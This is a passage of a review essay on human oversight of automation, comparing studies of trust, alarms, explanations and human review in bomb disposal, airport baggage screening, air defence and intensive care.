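Human-only switching was reliably faster than pure remote control. Mixed-initiative control did not differ reliably from either, which the researchers blame on a conflict for control between operator and software. Some operators left the planned path to read a hazard sign more closely. The software classified this as poor progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator then switched back. Participants said the software sometimes helped but also got in their way.

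The British Ministry of Defence helped fund this work. Parts of it should apply to bomb disposal, because in both jobs the operator works from camera pictures and a map, copes with a weak signal and has to report to others while driving. Autonomous driving could help on the way to the package, when the technician needs to talk to the team or study a building plan.

The results are a much poorer guide to what happens at the package. A technician who stops the robot there to look at something may be doing the most important part of the job, yet a switch that measures progress towards a goal would register the stop as failure. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin added ten seconds to a run's score for each collision, which is reasonable for a bump against an office wall but not for contact with a possible bomb. The participants, mostly students, also risked nothing worse than a slow time, whereas trust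 in Lee and See's sense requires that the person has something to lose.

### Grasping a chosen object

*Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) is the closest test of semi-autonomous handling. Six of the 12 participants had bomb disposal expertise, including three professional technicians. The other six had operated robots in an international robotics competition. None of them could see the robot directly. The tasks were to put a cylinder in a container, pull a cylinder out of a box while holding the box steady, and open a cabinet to press a button inside.

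Each person used four methods. In the first two, the operator moved a small replica of the robot's arms and the robot copied the movement. The operator saw only camera pictures in one of these, and had an added three-dimensional view in the other. In the third, the operator placed a virtual hand where the robot's hand should go, and the software planned the movement. In the fourth, the software also suggested each next step, using a model of the task learned in advance.

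With the last two methods, the screen showed an animation of the planned movement before the robot moved. The operator could replay it, approve it, or reject it and set a different goal. The operator therefore checked the plan while the robot was still, so delays in the link did not affect that decision.

With suggestions, operators worked about as fast as they did with direct remote control and faster than when they set every goal by hand. They also made fewer unintended contacts with the target object than with any other method, and reported less workload. The bomb disposal group was slower than the competition group when operators had to set the goals themselves, but the difference was no longer reliable with suggestions. Adding the three-dimensional view to direct control slowed operators without reliably making them more accurate.

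This is encouraging, but the experiment had no condition with deliberately bad suggestions, unlike the London simulation in which physicians received dangerous advice. It shows that people can work well with good suggestions, but not how many bad ones they would approve. The animation may not help them much with some errors, because the software plans the movement from its own estimate of where the object is and draws the animation over the same sensor data. If the estimate is 3 cm out, the animation may still show the gripper closing around the object. Live camera pictures provide a more independent check.

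Taking over halfway through a grasp is harder than stopping a vehicle on level ground. If the gripper has already lifted something, the operator has to hold it steady and put it down, perhaps after months without practising manual control. EOD COE's *Human-Machine Teaming*, an opinion piece from a NATO-linked bomb disposal centre, argues that technicians should keep up their manual skills for such cases. The piece offers no data, but some of Carpenter's interviewees also feared that people who depended on robots would get less practice at solving problems without them.

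### Recognising mines from the air

Bomb disposal most resembles airport baggage screening when software recognises ordnance, because the machine then makes a judgement about danger. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government agency, led a trial of such software with 33 Engineer Regiment in Essex. According to Dstl's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* (2026), the trial lasted several weeks and used dozens of replica mines and other munitions, spread across different kinds of terrain. Small drones collected sensor data, and Army operators used AI tools to find and identify the objects.

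Dstl describes the trial as a success and says it allowed bomb disposal experts to work faster. The announcement gives no hit or false alarm rates, so readers can't tell how much an operator should trust a detection or, more importantly, the absence of one. An operator can examine the image behind a detection and send the drone back for another look. But if the software marks nothing, the ground may be clear or the software may have missed a mine, and a buried mine may not show in an ordinary picture. Checking every unmarked area by other means would lose much of the time the drone saves.

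Dstl also reports that the AI models can quickly learn to recognise new threats and adapt to new surroundings. This is valuable when an enemy keeps changing its weapons, but it makes it harder for technicians to know when to trust the software. What a technician has learned over several months about which objects the software tends to miss may be out of date after retraining. The new version may recognise a new mine but do worse on an old one, so operators would need new hit and false alarm rates for each version, measured on terrain like their own. Dstl planned further trials in 2026 to guide the purchase of a system that soldiers could use in the field.

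## Ways to help operators judge when to trust the machine

Operators who are told the hit and false alarm rates of each new version of a mine detector still have to decide which of its detections to doubt. Designers and trainers have tried to help with methods such as graded alarms, explanations, and practice with feedback. These methods can change how readily operators follow a machine, how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or both.

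Suppose an agent gives 100 yes-or-no answers and 90 are right. Without help, operators accept 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Operators become more willing to follow the agent | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Operators become better at spotting errors | 81 | 8 | 89 |

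Making operators more willing to follow the agent leads to almost the same number of right decisions as making them better at spotting its errors. But operators who only become more willing to follow it accept eight of its ten errors, up from five, while those who become better at spotting errors accept two. This difference matters a great deal if an error can mean a missed bomb or a dangerous dose. Researchers can detect it only if their experiment includes wrong outputs and they count separately how often people accept right and wrong ones.

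### Telling operators how the machine fails

Operators who know what kinds of object fool a detector should be able to tell when to doubt it. *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a short written explanation is enough for this. In the study, 120 psychology students searched 256 grey X-ray images for guns and knives, with software that put a frame around suspicious objects. All the students knew that the software could be wrong. Half also read that it may mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look alike.

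The explanation did not improve detection, nor did it change how much students trusted the software or how often they followed it. Students who received it were slower, taking 1.59 seconds to report a weapon, compared with 1.37 for the others. When the software was less reliable, they also took about a second longer to clear a harmless bag. The only benefit was a lower reported workload when the software erred often and its false alarms were easy to recognise.

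The text may have been too general, because it gave a reason for the errors but no examples of the objects involved. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend trying longer, interactive training that shows people objects the software marks by mistake. Professional screeners might also make better use of such information than students.

The appearance of the errors mattered much more than the explanation. Students had a d′ of 2.14 when false alarms marked objects that resembled weapons, and 2.57 when the marked objects were obviously harmless. They followed 79% of the alarms in the first case and 70% in the second. (The paper's abstract reverses these results.) Raising the software's reliability from 72% to 91% had a smaller effect on d′. As detectors improve, the remaining false alarms may look more like real threats, so screeners could find them harder to dismiss.

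Nobody told the students how reliable the software was, and on average they underestimated the better version's reliability by 20 percentage points and the worse one's by 10. Stating the true figure would correct this, but only for the average case. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew how accurate their aid was and still did worse than the aid alone. The wording may matter too. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which people relied less on the software's silence when they read that it was right about 80% of the time than when they read that it failed 20% of the time. The wording made no difference to their performance.

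### Graded alarms

A graded alarm gives the operator some of the information that a yes-or-no alarm leaves out, because it separates clear cases from borderline ones. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared the two formats in a simulated subway checkpoint. The yes-or-no version displayed "Danger" or "Safe", while the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. In every 100 images, 30 contained a forbidden item. With software that was right 90% of the time, the graded messages had these meanings:

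| Message | Images per 100 | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 27 | 89% |
| Warning | 7 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 9 | 22% |
| Safe | 57 | 2% |

Six of the software's ten errors are among the 16 images with a "Warning" or "Possible safe" message. An operator could therefore concentrate on those images and mostly follow the software on the rest. When the software is right only 70% of the time, 64 images have one of these uncertain messages, so the operator's search is narrowed much less. In theory, grading should therefore help most when the software is accurate.

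Zhou found the opposite. With software that was 90% reliable, participants reached a d′ of about 2.8 with yes-or-no alarms but only 1.87 with graded ones, below the software's own 2.56. Zhou suggests that the graded alarms' extra messages confused people when the software was nearly always right.

This was the only reliable difference between the formats, and it comes from six people. The analysis covers 18 graduate students, six at each of three levels of reliability, so one or two who misread a message could have had a large effect on an average. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate systems, but the experiment gives little support for that, because the formats did not differ reliably at 70% or 80% reliability.

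Students who worked with the 90% reliable software gave their highest trust ratings to a version that hid every image the software classified as safe, though the difference was statistically reliable on only one of five scales. That version would have hidden three of every 30 forbidden items.

Confidence labels had a clearer effect in a larger experiment. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a label rating the software's confidence in each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

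When the label said "somewhat", students rejected more of the software's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, students who saw labels judged the advice no better than those who did not. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem among pilots who received advice about ice on their aircraft. Information about the system's confidence made the pilots less prone to follow its advice blindly, but many reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

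### Uncertainty in a written answer

A language model's answer may contain several claims, and the model's confidence may vary between them. Designers can display one confidence figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step in the reasoning, or coloured highlights on uncertain words. More detail should help the reader decide what to check.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested these displays with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a model that was right on four and wrong on four. They could follow links in the model's answers or search the web before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information, and the others each saw one of the three displays.

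| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Right decisions | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more, by a similar estimated amount when its answer was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). People who saw a figure for each step followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the clear layout led people to judge the answer from the display instead of looking for outside evidence.

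The experimenters deliberately did not correct the model's confidence figures, which tended to be too high. A display of these figures cannot help readers find errors if the model is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a display might work better with a model whose confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Designers can test how well it does so before they show the figures to anyone.

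### When explanations help

Explanations are probably the most popular way to help operators judge when to trust the machine. According to *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, showing the reasoning behind advice can help people calibrate their trust. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review, holds that recommendations must be interpretable to gain clinicians' trust, particularly when lives are at stake. But a persuasive explanation may also make a wrong recommendation harder to reject.

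An explanation is more likely to expose a machine's errors if it makes the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. A worked calculation can meet this condition because a reader can check one line without repeating the rest, but a picture of what influenced an image classifier may not, because the person still has to identify the object.

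In the experiment with uninhabited vehicles, fuller explanations did help. For half of the missions, students saw only how the software had weighted time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw which environmental factors it had used and their predicted effects on each vehicle. With this extra information, students judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload and more trust. They could compare the explanation with a map and figures on the same screen, which probably made faulty recommendations easier to recognise.

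Tatasciore and colleagues note that in two of their group's earlier experiments, the benefit came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In another study they cite, fuller explanations made people agree more often and judge the advice less well. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that explanations typically help people use automation better, but sometimes have no benefit or bias people towards agreement.

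*Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of explanation in simulated baggage screening. Of the 280 people in the analysis, some saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the software. Others saw two similar objects from the software's training images, and a smaller group had no explanation. The software was right on the first 12 bags, wrong on the next three and right on the last 24. The three errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for the others. Participants could open a bag to check its contents, but then had to wait 10 seconds for the next one.

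When the software made its three errors, people shown saliency maps had about 70% lower odds of agreeing with it than people shown pictures of similar objects, and they made more correct decisions. A highlighted patch on a harmless object gives the viewer a specific place to look, while pictures of two real guns may make a vaguely gun-shaped object look more like a gun. All the pictures came from the category the software had chosen, and Wang and colleagues think examples from other categories might have exposed more errors.

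However, people who were given explanations were not reliably more accurate over the whole session than people who weren't, so the experiment is better evidence that similar objects can mislead than that saliency maps help.

Neither kind of explanation gave participants much information when the software missed a weapon, because it had detected no object to highlight or compare. Participants read only that the software had found nothing suspicious. Those who could request explanations asked for them more often during false alarms and less often during misses. Explaining alarms may therefore improve compliance but do little to change reliance on the software when it raises no alarm, which is the more dangerous problem at a checkpoint.

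Trust ratings were misleading here too. Participants who had seen misses rated the software as less harmful and as having more integrity than participants who had seen false alarms did, although a missed weapon is the worse error. People who received explanations only on request reported more trust than those who always received them, but were no more accurate.

The conditions also differed from those at a checkpoint. The participants were novices, about two-thirds of the bags contained a forbidden item, and the researchers chose errors that were easy to see. Real detectors may fail more often on cluttered images, where their errors are harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues have begun a field study with officers from the US Transportation Security Administration.

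Specialists have not gained much from explanations either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it only to 88.5%, and that further gain could have been due to chance. In the London simulation, physicians did not reliably look at explanations more when the advice was dangerous.

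Explanations can even reduce trust. In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024) showed 47 critical-care physicians three cases, with predictions about whether each patient had bacteria in the blood. Some physicians saw the ten measurements that mattered most to the algorithm. Others saw the measurements that clinicians normally use, and some of this second group had to type the values in themselves.

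The physicians agreed with the predictions about equally often in all three groups. Those who saw the algorithm's own measurements reported less trust, though the statistical evidence was borderline. Users may therefore find a more faithful account of how software works less convincing than familiar information. All the predictions were accurate, so the experiment could not show which version would help a physician catch an error.

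### Deciding before seeing the answer

Operators can also make their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think through a case instead of quickly accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

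Operators who decide before seeing the agent's answer can spot disagreements and re-examine those cases. With the 90%-accurate agent and 80%-accurate operator described earlier, the two disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and those 26 include eight of the agent's ten errors. An operator who sees the agent's answer first may simply agree and never notice the conflict.

According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing methods have reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations in single-decision tasks. But three such methods failed when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking. The methods that work best also tend to frustrate people, and too many interruptions can add to their mental workload.

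The physicians in the London simulation wrote a prescription before they saw any advice, yet they would still have let through about one in six unsafe recommendations. An operator who decides first can see that the machine disagrees, but not which of them is right. People may also defend their first answer when the machine's is better.

At a checkpoint, software could wait to show its frame until the screener had searched the image. This might reduce the harm from miscues, because the frame could not draw the screener's eyes away from a knife during the first search. But a screener with 15 seconds per bag has little time for two decisions. Boskemper and colleagues varied when the advice appeared in simulated baggage screening, and people used it about equally inefficiently whatever the timing.

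### Practice on fictional threats

Screeners can learn from experience only if they find out whether they were right, and real threats are too rare for them to learn much from. Airports help fill this gap by inserting fictional threats into images of real bags. The system, called threat image projection, selects a threat from a library, adjusts its colour and density to fit the bag, and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then gets feedback.

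Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that threat image projection also makes threats less rare, which should counteract screeners' tendency to miss rare targets. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate on the projected threat images must take further training and pass a test before they return to work.

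The inserted threats do not always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 such images from one European airport. After correcting for the larger share of missed threats in their sample, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it was in an implausible hiding place, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

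Screeners at this airport found 88% of the inserted threats, but they would probably find a smaller share of real ones. If they found 98% of the unrealistic threats because those stood out, they would have found only about 83% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. Screeners may also learn to look for signs of image editing instead of signs of a bomb.

Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the system useful because most images looked realistic and screeners who do well on it also do better in a certification test. They recommend inserting more threats into packed bags, where overlapping objects make a combined image more believable. Airports could also use complete images of bags prepared in advance, but only where the screener cannot see that the real bag is different.

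Managers also need each screener's false alarm rate, because a screener could raise their hit rate on inserted threats by calling more bags suspicious.

The feedback also concerns how well screeners detect threats themselves, not how well they use the machine's alarms. To teach screeners when to doubt a detector, airports would need practice images that included its typical hits, misses, false alarms and miscues. Feedback on those images could show screeners which objects the detector marks by mistake and which bombs it misses. The written explanation in the 2020 experiment did not include this information. The mix of images would have to resemble real work, or screeners might learn to trust alarms too much.

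### Repairing trust after an error

An operator who sees a machine fail may stop using it even if it is usually right. Researchers have therefore tried to restore trust with apologies, explanations and warnings about uncertainty.

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed people videos of house searches in which a drone advised them whether to move carefully or proceed normally. Everyone searched two houses, one with a drone that reported how certain it was and one with a drone that did not. The drone correctly warned of an obstacle on the first floor, which in one house was a booby trap, but later gave wrong advice. Half of the participants then heard an apology that expressed regret and gave a reason for the error.

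Both the 64 civilians and the 65 military participants reported more trust in the drone that stated its uncertainty. If the drone had stated its uncertainty, civilians' trust also fell less after the wrong advice and recovered more after an apology. The military participants showed neither effect. Remedies that work with civilian volunteers may therefore not work with a bomb disposal team.

The experiment measured only what people said about their trust, so it does not show whether the apology or the statements of uncertainty helped anyone recognise wrong advice. Trust can also recover without an apology. In the baggage experiment by Wang and colleagues, people went back to agreeing with the software once it was right again, and their trust ratings were higher at the end than at the start.

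Whether operators should trust a machine again after an error depends on why it failed. If a drone missed a tripwire because of a brief fault that engineers have since fixed, it is reasonable to trust it again. If it missed the wire because its camera works badly in dim light, the team should trust it less in the next dark room. Telling the team why the drone failed would help them distinguish these cases, while an apology would not.

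## Decisions that stand without human review

Apologies, explanations and practice can help only an operator who has a decision to make, and some arrangements remove that decision for part of the work. Airports can do this in two ways. With binding alarms, staff search every bag that sets off the detector, whatever anyone thinks of the image, and a screener views the images of the other bags. With binding silence, staff see an image only if the machine raises an alarm, and all other bags pass without anyone viewing their images.

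When a machine's alarms are binding, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary search, and the person searching the bag discovers the mistake within minutes. When its decisions to clear bags are binding, a threat it misses gets through, and nobody is in a position to notice. If only the alarms are binding, screeners can still find threats the machine missed, and they cannot dismiss the ones it found. If only the clearances are binding, screeners review just the bags that set off an alarm, so they can affect detection only by dismissing true alarms, which lowers it.

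### The case for binding alarms

CASRA wrote in 2021 that airports in most countries with explosives detectors for cabin bags already sent every alarmed bag to secondary search. Some countries use on-screen alarm resolution instead to reduce the number of searches.

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared the two policies in experiments with screeners from two international airports. Detection of explosives was better when alarms were binding than when screeners could dismiss them or had no detector. Binding alarms led to slightly more false alarms overall, at a level the researchers considered acceptable in practice. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well, so the detector helped them only with bare explosives. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find more of both.

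Sterchi (2019), in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, reports that alarms improved detection of bare explosives only when screeners could not overrule them. A second look at an ambiguous image adds little, whereas a trace test or a hand search provides new evidence. Binding alarms also reduce the danger from miscues, because staff open the bag even when the frame is around the wrong object.

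An airport can make alarms binding by instructing screeners to refer every marked bag or by having the equipment divert those bags automatically. A screener facing a long queue can ignore the instruction but cannot stop the diversion.

The main objection to binding alarms is the number of searches they require. In Sterchi's computer simulations, the checkpoint processed fewer bags as the detector's false alarm rate rose, although it helped to resolve alarms quickly and to have screeners who raised few false alarms themselves. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of bags. Airports can therefore use binding alarms only if the detector is accurate enough, or if they raise its alarm threshold and accept that it will miss more threats.

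The screener's work on the other images is just as important when alarms are binding. Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners keep checking every image for bombs as well as weapons, because detectors miss some bombs that only visual inspection can find.

### The case for binding silence

Checked bags have long been cleared without human review when the scanner raises no alarm. At US airports, which scan about a million checked bags a day, nobody takes part in screening a bag until the scanner's algorithm flags something, according to *Luggage Screening Standards Prove Their Value*, a page from NIST, the American standards institute. The *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, also describes equipment that clears some checked bags without a screener seeing the image.

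A bag that set off no alarm was cleared without human review only if the machine had examined all of it. A National Academies committee, which met in 2008 and 2009, found that some bags went straight to the inspection room without anyone reviewing the image, including bags with objects too dense for the X-rays and bags badly positioned in the scanner.

The same committee reported a TSA estimate that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year. At a million bags a day, one point adds 10,000 bags to resolve each day. The scanners recorded data on false alarms and their causes, but the committee found that nobody collected or analysed those data comprehensively. Misses would be even harder to study, because a missed bomb produces no alarm to record.

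Letting a scanner clear bags without human review suits checked baggage better than cabin baggage. A passenger cannot reach a knife in the hold, so the machine mainly has to find explosives. In the cabin, guns and knives matter as well. In 2024, TSA's scanners marked explosives but officers had to find weapons themselves, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). If officers had not reviewed bags that such a scanner cleared, a gun would have gone through unless something else in the bag set off the alarm.

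David Pekoske, then head of TSA, wanted software that could detect all prohibited items. He expected officers to view fewer images and concentrate harder on those that triggered an alarm. CDO Magazine's *TSA to Use AI to Detect Prohibited Items at US Airports* quotes him as saying that a day with 3.1 million passengers produces well over six million images, and that TSA's own tests had shown that constant review was tiring.

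Officers who saw only alarmed images would also meet threats more often, which might partly counteract the low-prevalence effect.

In June 2026, the software company SeeTrue (2026) announced that TSA and a Department of Homeland Security laboratory had demonstrated its "image on alarm only" software with a CT scanner at Nashville International Airport. The demonstration was part of a field assessment of cabin bag screening and followed laboratory tests and an earlier demonstration at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas. SeeTrue doesn't give a hit rate, false alarm rate or number of bags, or say whether officers viewed images of bags that raised no alarm as a safeguard during the assessment. The announcement is therefore evidence of official interest but not of performance.

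Suppliers are preparing for wider use. Smiths Detection (2026) says the European certification its software received in April 2026 clears the way for alarm-only screening. In August, the company announced a TSA certification for prohibited-item software. An airport can use certified software and still have a screener view every image.

When software clears bags without human review, airports need a separate way to discover what it misses. Real threats are so rare that checking a sample of the unseen images would almost never reveal one, so airports would have to send test objects through the scanner. About 400 test bags would measure a hit rate of 75% to within roughly four percentage points, and guns, knives and explosives would each need a separate set. Fictional threats inserted after the software has analysed the image would test only the screener. An ICAO working paper suggests using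 synthetic data and simulations to test AI in rare scenarios and to monitor it over time. How useful such tests are depends on how closely the test items resemble the objects that people try to smuggle.

### Comparing the two with the same detector

The comparison below takes the hit rate (75%) and false alarm rate (7%) of the detector simulated in 2025, applies them to threats in general and adds assumptions about people that no experiment measured together:

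- Screeners find 80% of the threats that the machine misses.
- They uphold 90% of true alarms when they are free to dismiss them.
- They uphold 20% of false alarms.
- They flag 5% of the harmless bags on which the machine is silent.
- A search always finds the threat.

Screening then catches 95% of threats if alarms are binding (75% + 25% × 0.8) and 67.5% if silence is binding (75% × 0.9). With a detector that finds 95% of threats, these figures rise to 99% and 85.5%. The last two columns show the work per 10,000 harmless bags, with the false alarm rate still at 7%.

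| Arrangement | Threats caught, 75% detector | Threats caught, 95% detector | Images people view | Bags searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding alarms | 95% | 99% | 9,300 | 1,165 |
| Binding silence | 67.5% | 85.5% | 700 | 140 |
| Neither binds | 87.5% | 89.5% | 10,000 | 605 |
| Both bind | 75% | 95% | 0 | 700 |

If viewing an image takes 5 seconds and a search takes 3 minutes, staff work about 71 hours when the machine's alarms are final and about 8 hours when its decisions not to alarm are final. That difference explains much of the interest in the second arrangement.

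In the table, a screener who views everything and may dismiss alarms catches more threats than the machine alone when the detector is the weaker one, but fewer when it is the better one, because there are more true alarms to dismiss and fewer misses to find. On these assumptions, the screener catches fewer threats than the machine alone once the detector's hit rate passes 89%.

The assumptions about people are generous. A screener with a d′ of 2.0 who found 80% of threats would flag about 12% of harmless bags, more than twice the assumed share. In the 2022 experiment with bombs hidden in electronic devices, Huegli and colleagues measured much weaker performance. Their rates give these results:

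| Arrangement | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Binding alarms | 85% | 80% |
| Binding silence | 44% | 35% |
| Neither binds (as tested) | 54% | 39% |
| Both bind | 75% | 75% |

The researchers tested only the arrangement in the third row, and screeners might behave differently under the others. Screeners who saw only images that had triggered an alarm might dismiss fewer true alarms. Those who saw only images without alarms might search less carefully, because threats would be rarer in those images.

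The two arrangements also need different thresholds. Lowering the threshold alone could raise the 2025 detector's hit rate to 95%, but its false alarm rate would rise to about 31%. Searching that many bags would close a checkpoint. Under binding silence, a screener at first only has to look at an image after each false alarm, so a lower threshold is practical. But if 3% of bags contained a threat, the share of alarms that were true would fall from 25% to 9%, and screeners might no longer uphold nine in ten of the true alarms.

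### Action unless somebody vetoes it

At the sixth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a machine goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action in time, whereas at the fifth it needs approval in advance. The two levels work alike when the operator is paying attention and has time to judge. If the operator fails to respond because they are busy, confused or too slow, the machine goes ahead at the sixth level but not at the fifth.

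Suppose an operator judges 70% of a machine's proposals in time. Of those, the operator approves 90% of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Right actions carried out | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Only with approval | 63% | 14% |
| Unless vetoed | 93% | 44% |

The operator's judgement is the same in both rows, so the whole difference comes from the 30% of proposals that nobody judges in time. Letting the machine act unless vetoed makes sense if failing to act is the worse error, as when a missile is approaching, but requiring approval is safer if a wrong action cannot be undone. A bomb disposal robot's arm works by continuous approval if it moves only while the technician holds down a button, and by veto if it moves until someone presses "stop".

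The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how both arrangements can fail. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked its full communications links with other units. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had emphasised quick reactions and trust in the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

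The Tornado's crew died even though human operators had to approve the launch. The operators had little evidence that was independent of the machine's mistaken classification. The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the operators had waited.

In April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a false missile track and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without an order. The power to veto a launch is of little use if operators do not realise the system is about to fire.

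The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in a report released in 2005. It found that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it called for more operator involvement. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles. At a hypothetical error rate of one friendly flight in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, the system would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A rule suited to frequent attacks can therefore become dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

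### Closed-loop control in intensive care

In closed-loop control, a device measures something about the patient and changes the treatment by itself. For example, a pump may give a vasopressor and adjust the rate to keep blood pressure on target. In its simplest form, the calculation is

new rate = old rate + gain × (target pressure − measured pressure),

where the gain determines how strongly the pump reacts. If the target is 70 mmHg, the measured pressure is 60 and the gain is 0.002, the pump raises the rate by 0.02, from 0.10 to 0.12 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A pump that does this once a minute makes up to 1,440 adjustments a day. No nurse could approve each one, so staff choose the target, set limits on the dose and watch the overall result.

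Desebbe and colleagues (2022), in *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion*, randomly assigned 40 intensive care patients who had just had heart surgery to closed-loop or manual control of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Over two hours, patients' blood pressure was too low about 1% of the time with the closed loop and about 12% with manual control. The trial was too small and short to show whether patients recovered better.

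The benefit also depends on what staff would otherwise do. In a trial of 144 patients published by Lellouche and colleagues in 2006, a system that gradually reduced breathing support cut the typical time on a ventilator from 12 days to 7.5. Rose and colleagues found no comparable benefit in an Australian unit in 2008, probably because its experienced nurses, each usually caring for one ventilated patient, were already adjusting the support promptly.

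These tasks suit automation better than choosing a sepsis treatment plan does. Each adjustment is small, its effect appears within minutes, and the device can correct it. But the correction depends on an accurate sensor reading. If the pressure sensor slips about 14 cm below the level of the heart, it reads roughly 10 mmHg too high. The pump then reduces the drug dose until the reading returns to the target of 70 mmHg, while the patient's real pressure is 60. No pressure alarm sounds, because the reading is on target.

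Successful control can also hide an illness that is getting worse. If a patient is bleeding internally, the pump may hold the pressure at 70 by raising the dose from 0.10 to 0.40. A nurse controlling the pump manually would have noticed each increase, but under closed-loop control staff need an alarm on the dose as well as on the pressure, because the rising dose is the warning sign. Designers also have to decide what the pump should do if it loses the sensor's signal. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a robot arm, but suddenly stopping a vasopressor can be fatal. Holding the last dose and alerting staff may be safer.

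### The hardest task with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to monitor the machine, take over when it fails, and do the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

Automation itself makes both remaining jobs difficult. Skills fade without use, so a person who takes over after months of monitoring may be clumsier than one who does the work daily. That person also knows less about the current situation, yet the machine is most likely to fail when conditions are unusual. If designers installed the machine because it decides better or faster than people, the person monitoring it cannot reliably check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems,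 which seldom need intervention, may require the most investment in training.

ICAO now applies this argument to airport security. It advises airports to maintain skills that staff do not need every day, such as the full hand search that replaces a body scanner when the scanner breaks down. When a machine's decision not to raise an alarm is final, screeners risk losing the skill of finding a threat in an unmarked image. Airports could maintain this skill by sending screeners a random share of the images the machine did not flag, with test threats added.

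Bainbridge's argument relies partly on evidence that people cannot watch for long when very little happens, which may not apply directly to a checkpoint. Sterchi reports that screeners in a quiet room away from the checkpoint worked for an hour without a decline in performance, although they felt more distress than colleagues who took a break every 20 minutes. However, those screeners had to decide on every image, while someone who waits for a reliable machine to fail has much less to do.

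A nominal human check can be worse than none. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often cannot do the checking the policies require, and that the promise of a check then makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable.

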